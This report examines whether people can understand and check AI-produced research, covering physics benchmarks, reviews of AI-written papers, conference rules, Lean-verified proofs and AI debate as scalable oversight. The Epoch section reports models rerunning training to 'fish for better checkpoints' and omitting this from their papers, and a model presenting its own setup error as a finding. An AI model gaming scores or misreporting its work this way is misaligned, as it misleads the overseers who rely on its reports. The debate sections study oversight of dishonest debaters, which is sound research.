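Someone who plants errors has to know the right answer, and in some fields the experts' own answers are becoming less reliable than the best AI system's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers turned the answers into hard-to-guess numbers so they could grade them without reading the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and ordinary computing tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

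Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Each faulty solution would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points, and readers of the uncorrected results would have attributed the specialists' errors to Astra.

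The specialists recognised their mistakes when disagreement with Astra's answers led them to look again. They understood the physics well enough to settle who was right, which is more encouraging for human oversight than the scores alone. But if Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have checked. Some specialists had also used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Because the grading covered only final answers, the study does not show whether a physicist could have followed Astra's derivations.

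Weaker models made some errors that would have been obvious to an expert. Two of these models, for example, took formulas from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime and used them unchanged in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 of the 50 right, and its errors were subtler. In one, it used starting data from a relevant paper, although the problem had specified different data. A hurried reader might well approve of that, since the numbers came from a respectable source. Subtler errors would make a better model's work harder to check, though the evidence for this pattern is a handful of errors and the researchers' impressions of them.

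### Can reviewers catch a bad paper by an AI?

A few developers have sent AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. The makers of AI Scientist-v2 entered three papers in a workshop at ICLR, another large AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language research, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, with people helping prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

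It is hard to learn much about reviewers from these acceptances, because the papers may have deserved acceptance or may have been lucky. A developer that can generate papers easily can also keep submitting them. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits ten has a 65% chance that at least one gets in (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and doesn't have to report any rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used reviewers who knew the question unusually well. They found two teams with unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, gave each team's research question to an AI agent, and asked team members to review the agent's work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles what it can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use and time on specialised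 chips for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent tried a few ways of detecting the change without success, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that type could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". He could say so with confidence because he had spent months on the same question.

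Both reviewers also complained that they could hardly tell what the agents had done. The first drafts were so hard to read that Kirgis and colleagues had already told the agents to rewrite them, but Nguyen still found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". In peer review, a reviewer who cannot follow a paper's argument may recommend rejection without showing that anything in it is false, so the author has to make the work understandable. AI developers' capability thresholds have no default that counts incomprehensibility against the work, and a comprehension threshold would in effect add one.

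The rejections are good evidence that well-informed experts can still recognise poor AI research, but they cover only two papers. Both were bad, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have had the same record. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond control, and they released the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation.

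The agents also had AI reviewers, which did surprisingly well. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised Nguyen's main criticism, that failing with six hand-designed statistics does not prove that nothing could work. But it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agent added caveats when it needed to start again. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation". Because none of the agents' papers was good, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything.

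### What a paper can leave out

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a problem that careful reading would not have solved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a new method for training AI. Epoch compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none of it.

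When the models stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs to take advantage of the random variation between them. This can make a useless method look good. If the method's results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true performance. The models' transcripts showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its paper mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's paper did not mention them.

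A reviewer who had only Sol's paper could have understood every sentence and still believed the result. Epoch's staff found the problem because they had the transcripts and went through each submission. Human authors also leave out failed attempts, and reviewers rarely see their notes. But an AI agent usually leaves a complete record, so a journal could ask for it. That would help only as long as the record is legible and somebody has time to read it.

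Other failures were visible to anyone who knew the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's employees do and graded the results by the same standards. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The mistake is easy to understand once someone points it out, but a reader who saw only the conclusion might have repeated it.

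In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. The human graders distinguished two models that automatic tests could not, so their understanding still added information.

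These results are consistent with the physics results if the type of task matters. Astra beat the experts' answer key on calculations with a single right answer, but experts still found plenty to object to in open-ended research, which requires deciding which experiment is worth running and what it proves. Neither set of studies shows how reviewers would handle a subtle error in an otherwise excellent paper by a strong model, because nobody planted such errors.

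### Too little time or too little understanding?

A reviewer who approves a wrong paper may have been unable to understand it, or may have understood it but not had time to check it. Only the first case would be a reason to think that AI-assisted work had become too hard for its evaluators to understand.

One of the physics problems is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the study of black holes, in a four-dimensional setting. A physicist who co-wrote the paper solving the five-dimensional version needed about a day to adapt his own calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern AI agents, the few other experts with the right background would have needed several days. A reviewer who spends two hours on a paper could not redo that calculation, even if she could explain every step.

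Other reviewers don't understand the work, but someone else does. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and a specialist in one area may not know the terms used in another. Large conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and Kirgis and colleagues note that this often leaves inexperienced people or non-specialists to judge the work. If such a reviewer misses an error, the conference needs a different reviewer, and it has learned little about whether people can understand the paper.

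Researchers could separate these causes by planting errors in AI-assisted papers and giving some specialists two hours to review them, others two days, and a third group two days plus the code and the AI's records. The main problem would be time if the extra days made most of the difference, and access if the code and records did. There would be evidence of a real comprehension gap if well-matched experts with two days and all the materials still could not find the errors, or could not recognise them when shown. None of the AI studies above produced such evidence. The physicists recognised their errors, and the original authors and Epoch's graders could explain what was wrong with the papers they marked down.

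That is reassuring about what people can understand with enough effort. But errors still get through when nobody has time to look for them, as with unread code, and the number of papers per reviewer is rising fast.

### What the new rules test

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's 2027 committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions without new limits, and possibly many more. It also reported that ICLR submissions had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. STOC's public list now has 1,665 papers, even though the committee adopted a limit.

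The committee also worried that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the solution. Baxt's reviewers missed most of the errors, but when the older studies of peer review were done, an author normally understood a paper before submitting it. The reviewer of an AI-written paper may be the first person to try to understand it.

STOC's rules deal with these two worries separately. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, which protects reviewers' time. Authors must put their names on their papers and let STOC publish them on submission, partly to discourage unfinished drafts. Because the papers are public, reviewers can also run them through an AI system without breaking confidentiality. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, reviewers who use AI remain responsible for their reviews, and authors must disclose any substantial use of AI.

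To test understanding, STOC requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to appear on screen and give the talk. If the video misses the deadline, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

The video is a fairly weak explanation test. An author could memorise an AI-written script and deliver it well. Nobody asks follow-up questions, such as what would happen if an assumption changed, and those are where a memorised explanation usually fails. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching them all would take at least 555 hours. A short live interview would test more, but it would also take more of the reviewers' time, which the limit on submissions is meant to save. The video may still deter people who have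 no idea what their paper contains, and that alone could be worth the trouble, but it doesn't show that the proof is correct.

For its 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini, partly to help them find technical mistakes before submitting. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in its 2026 rules. Under the 2027 rules described in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), authors may use it if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. This makes clear who is to blame for an error, but an author can accept responsibility for a paper without understanding it.

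arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, has a more basic problem. Its volunteer moderators decide what it will host, and they do not carry out peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 1, nobody may submit more than two papers a month. arXiv calls this a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

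The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, arguing that arXiv is letting the time of human moderators limit how much science enters the record when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a productive and careful scientist can use up her allowance because of a moderator's mistake. The complaint is reasonable, because the rule takes no account of quality and allows a person to submit two worthless papers a month but not three good ones.

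Of these rules, the one in STOC's video instructions is closest to a comprehension threshold. It lets reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. An author who cannot explain a correct theorem could therefore have the paper rejected, even if a proof checker had confirmed every step.

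## Does a computer-checked proof remove the need to understand it?

A computer-checked proof can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody can follow the argument. Mathematicians have been in this position since November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, previously the most famous unsolved problem in their subject. AI systems now write such proofs about software as well as mathematics, and these proofs are the clearest cases of verifying a result without understanding why it is true. But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to understand that statement and judge whether it is the one they care about.

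### What the computer checks

In a formal proof, every step follows from basic assumptions, called axioms, by a fixed rule of logic. There are usually too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use a program called a proof checker. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its users have built a library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that anyone can use in a new proof.

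Formal proofs used to take people years to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines long, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about such a proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog:

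- Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
- Could the proof depend on a bug in Lean?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs a person who understands the statement. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless version might use Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and would then be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

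People would notice this mistake fairly quickly, because nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can be true, in which case Lean will accept a proof of it.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

Suppose a bank asks an AI system for a program that transfers money, with a proof that transfers never create or destroy any. Ann has £100, Ben has £50 and Cara has nothing. Ann sends Ben £30, but the program pays it to Cara. If the three balances are a, b and c, and the amount is x, the total afterwards is:

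(a − x) + b + (c + x) = a + b + c

The proof is valid for every amount. In this case, the new balances are £70, £50 and £30, which still add up to £150. Ben hasn't been paid, even though the bank has a proof of exactly what it asked for.

The bank might then ask for the stricter property that the sender's new balance is a − x, the receiver's is b + x, and nobody else's changes. This still allows an error if the programmer has defined balances as natural numbers, because when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0. Ann can then send Ben £130. Her balance becomes 100 − 130 = 0 and his becomes £180, so the bank has created £30. A reader who took the minus sign to mean ordinary subtraction would miss the problem. To prevent it, the statement also has to require that x is no larger than a.

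In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built several small Lean files to show how a proof can mislead. Five of them appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automatic checks could detect some of the tricks, such as adding a convenient axiom. But three files that relied on misleading definitions or types passed every automatic check, including one by a separate proof checker. A person could find the flaw in those files only by reading the statement and its definitions.

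A paper and its code can also differ when nobody is trying to mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports in his Xena post that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who knew only that the code existed might have assumed it did.

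Checking a statement can itself be a large job. Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. One formal version of the statement, without any proof, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

### How well do people understand the proofs of 2026?

People understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before Claude formalised it. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Claude followed a 1995 account of the human proof. The formalisation made people more certain of an argument they already had.

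In other cases, an AI system found the argument first and people then came to understand it. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that no method could solve it for a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than about n² steps. An internal Anthropic model found a way to do it in about n^1.9992 steps, and a similarly small improvement for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof before publishing it in October as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. This is good evidence that they understood it, because strengthening an argument usually takes more than following it.

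The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs. It is about polynomials that take many yes-or-no variables and give a number from 0 to 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial's output varies enough, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. If so, an ordinary computer could look up that variable, find the next influential one, and continue until the output hardly varies. It could therefore imitate a quantum computer on most inputs without needing exponentially more lookups.

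The startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to find a proof, which it announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it anyway because the proof checker Lean had verified it and other experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an explanation for other researchers.

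It is less clear how deeply people understand OpenAI's computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work the proof relied on. To notice this, they had to know where the proof's ideas came from, which Lean cannot check.

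### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 claim about where a function that encodes the prime numbers can equal zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times as many as Mathlib, and came without a paper explaining it.

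Volunteers needed only a day to verify the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, it matters that several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

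There is therefore very little doubt that the hypothesis is true. But McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, writes that no human has read the code through, and quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Torres also reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

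People may still be able to understand the proof. It is only two weeks old, and Alpöge made little effort to keep it short. He first said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary. A rule that required comprehension would at least have given him a reason to shorten it.

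The mathematician Terence Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that his field should put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results. McBurnett quotes his hope that each result will be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Until that happens for the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians can use the theorem, but they cannot easily tell which ideas in its proof would work on other problems.

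### Readers make mistakes too

Before Lean, mathematicians relied on readers to find errors, and sometimes readers did. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* records that they withdrew it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, a smaller result that the main proof depended on. Aaronson had already written a blog post about the proof, so his expertise on the problem did not protect him from an argument that looked right.

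The classification of finite simple groups was a much harder test. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, published in October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had formalised the proof in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Experts had understood the proof well enough to use the theorem for decades but had missed mistakes in it.

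Buzzard notes in his Xena post a weakness of the formal version, which is that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. He had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to none of the regular families. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

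That evidence catches some mistakes better than others. If a bad definition left a genuine group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were too broad, so that one entry on the list covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would become weaker and easier to prove. A proof wouldn't reveal that mistake, so a person would have to find it by reading the definitions.

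This problem could grow as AI systems add definitions faster than people can check them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### What did Anthropic prove about 123 software libraries?

People who want to rely on AI-written code that nobody has read have reason to want proofs about it. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) says one reason for the new interest in software verification is that AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of programs.

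The largest recent example involves existing code written by people. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Programmers usually look for crashes in such libraries by fuzzing, or running a small test program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Fuzzing can't try every possible input. Even a three-byte input has 256³, or nearly 17 million, possible values.

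A proof can cover every input at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 compiled fuzz-test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code that must hold). The proofs apply only within a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

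These are strong guarantees against a common kind of security flaw. During the work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). But the guarantees don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, and they establish that a program gives the right answer only where an assertion tests for it. For example, a library that decompresses files could return a blank page every time without crashing. OpenNET also reports a stronger result, a proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's version of the compression tool zlib follows the published standard.

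A proof about the RISC-V version of a program doesn't automatically apply to the x86 version, because a compiler produces different instructions for each processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V processors but harder to model. Leip's team has published what it believes is the first proof covering a complete x86 program of its kind running on Linux.

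A correct proof about a program does not cover the software the program runs on unless the formal model includes that software. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. Fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needed to run. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

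Nobody could realistically check Claude's proofs by reading them. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports a billion. The statements being proved are far more manageable, partly because Claude did not write them from scratch. The team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so what to test had already been decided.

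A developer has less protection if the same AI system writes the program, decides what to prove about it, and proves it, because a misunderstanding of the task could affect all three steps. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer who had a model formalise some of Anthropic's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run cannot yet establish that the code is correct, because the hard part is now choosing the right specification and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if people believe this, but the bank example shows why they are right.

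### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

Philosophers began arguing about proofs that nobody could read long before AI could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest possible counterexample, so no counterexample could exist. The computer needed more than a thousand hours, and no mathematician could repeat its work by hand.

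In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that accepting the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can read all of it and see that it works. Nobody had done this for the four-color proof. Mathematicians accepted the part carried out by computer because they trusted the machine, much as physicists trust an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment.

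Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician. Simon proves many results in the normal way, and other Martians come to trust him. He then starts justifying new theorems with only "Simon says", and the others accept them. Tymoczko thought this would plainly not be proof, and asked how an appeal to a computer was any different.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. He thought a valid argument stays the same kind of thing even when it is too long for a person to read, and that computers are a new way of checking it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that mathematicians had always depended on this sort of evidence. Someone who does a long calculation on paper relies on her memory and handwriting, and anyone who uses her answer without redoing the calculation relies on her having done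 it correctly.

The critics have the better argument about whether we can know that a theorem is true. Simon's followers have only his word, but anyone with a large enough computer can run several independent checkers on the Riemann proof. Tymoczko's objection is also weaker against formal proofs than it was against Appel and Haken's original program, which was not formally verified, and mathematicians have since formalised the four-colour theorem. But none of this gives anyone the insight that a surveyable proof would.

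Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take up this complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a real proof must be something people can share and understand, so they don't count the Riemann code as one. They concede that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but a bank or hospital that needs to know whether its software will crash can rely on a sound guarantee without understanding why it holds.

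### What each kind of threshold would stop

A threshold based on verification would allow the Riemann proof, because independent checkers have confirmed every step and experts understand the statement it proves. A threshold based on comprehension would stop it, at least for now, because nobody can explain the argument or predict what would happen if part of it changed. If that threshold required people to understand the proofs as well as what they establish, it would also stop the proofs for the 123 libraries. Programmers would then lose strong protection against crashes, with no obvious gain in safety.

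But a rule that required only verification would allow the bank's faulty transfer program, because the program satisfies the property the bank chose. A more sensible rule would let computers check the proof and require people to understand the statement, its definitions and the assumptions about the world outside the program. Evaluators would have to explain in their own words what the proof guarantees and name a harm that the guarantee wouldn't prevent. This would be fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and already vetted. For the classification of finite simple groups, someone would first have to read the 5,600 lines of definitions.

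The rule would help much less with an AI agent's intentions. A developer can ask for a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory, because that property has an exact definition. Nobody has yet found a formal statement that means "this model is not trying to deceive the people who oversee it", so a proof checker can't yet verify that claim.

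## Does debate between AI systems help people judge answers they cannot check?

A proof checker helps only if someone can write down exactly what needs proving. Many important questions, such as whether a research plan is sound, have no such statement. For these, AI safety researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides and a less able judge decides. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems more able than themselves.

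In most experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, where one AI system argues for one answer, which is the usual comparison. But the largest gains came when the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't. There is little evidence that debate helps people judge more accurately than they would by trusting an AI system that is usually right.

### A debate about prime numbers

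*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting the prime numbers in a range. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 128, and the judge can add and can check whether one number at a time is prime. One AI system, Alice, answers 32, and another, Bob, gives the correct answer, 31.

Alice must now say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to 32. They do, and since 32 is the wrong total, at least one of the figures must be wrong. Bob names the wrong half, and Alice has to split it again.

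| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her figures for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 32 | 18 and 14 | Upper |
| 65–128 | 14 | 7 and 7 | Lower |
| 65–96 | 7 | 4 and 3 | Upper |
| 81–96 | 3 | 1 and 2 | Upper |
| 89–96 | 2 | 2 and 0 | Lower |
| 89–92 | 2 | 1 and 1 | Upper |
| 91–92 | 1 | 1 and 0 | Lower |

After seven splits, Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge works out that 91 = 7 × 13, so Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to point to, so her best strategy was to be honest from the start. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30.

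Debates in ordinary language follow the same pattern. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, not everything that could be said about both places. The debate ends when one of the debaters has no useful reply.

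### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues' main hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require.

A judge working alone can decide only questions she can answer in a reasonable time. Computer scientists call this class of questions P, for polynomial time, because the time needed to answer them grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If an AI system gives her a solution to check, she can handle the class NP, which includes problems, such as large sudokus, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

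Debate adds an opponent. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y. Alice can be sure of winning if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE using only polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take impossibly long.

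Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who applies her rule without error, while real people tend to accept a weak argument if they already believe its conclusion. The judge in the original experiment was a program, not a person, and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns to choose them. Unlike debaters who use words, who can lie about almost anything, these debaters could not lie about what a pixel showed.

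### Arguments too long to check

Bob beat Alice because he always knew which half contained the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which can arise when he doesn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) explains that a debater on the wrong side can build a chain of argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short reply.

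Suppose Alice argues in 100 steps that a new drug is safe, and each step is 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bob can tell that the argument probably fails somewhere, but any step he disputes is 99% likely to be sound. A judge who watched him lose one dispute after another would side with Alice. Alice may not know where the error is either, so questioning her wouldn't necessarily expose it.

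Theorists have since repaired parts of the original scheme, in which an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. These debates also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

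In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each, so it can express doubt about the whole argument without finding the faulty step. The method's guarantee requires a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. Alice's case for the drug isn't stable, because raising each step's chance of being right from 99% to 99.9% would raise the whole argument's chance from 37% to 90%. The method therefore rewards debaters for finding more stable arguments, but some true claims may not have a stable argument.

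Researchers have also begun to study how much of the judge's attention a debate requires (*Debate is efficient with your time*, 2026). This matters for supervising large numbers of AI outputs, but it doesn't show whether people judge them well.

### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments with people, in 2022, found that short debates did not help them answer hard questions about a story. Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with questions from the same collection. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael's team attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger gap in knowledge, because the judges could not read the story at all.

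Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. Non-experts were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with neither. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

In both studies the debaters had read the story and the judge had not, so a debater could win by quoting the right passage. That is useful, but someone who has the whole proof or program and can't follow it faces a different problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

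Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

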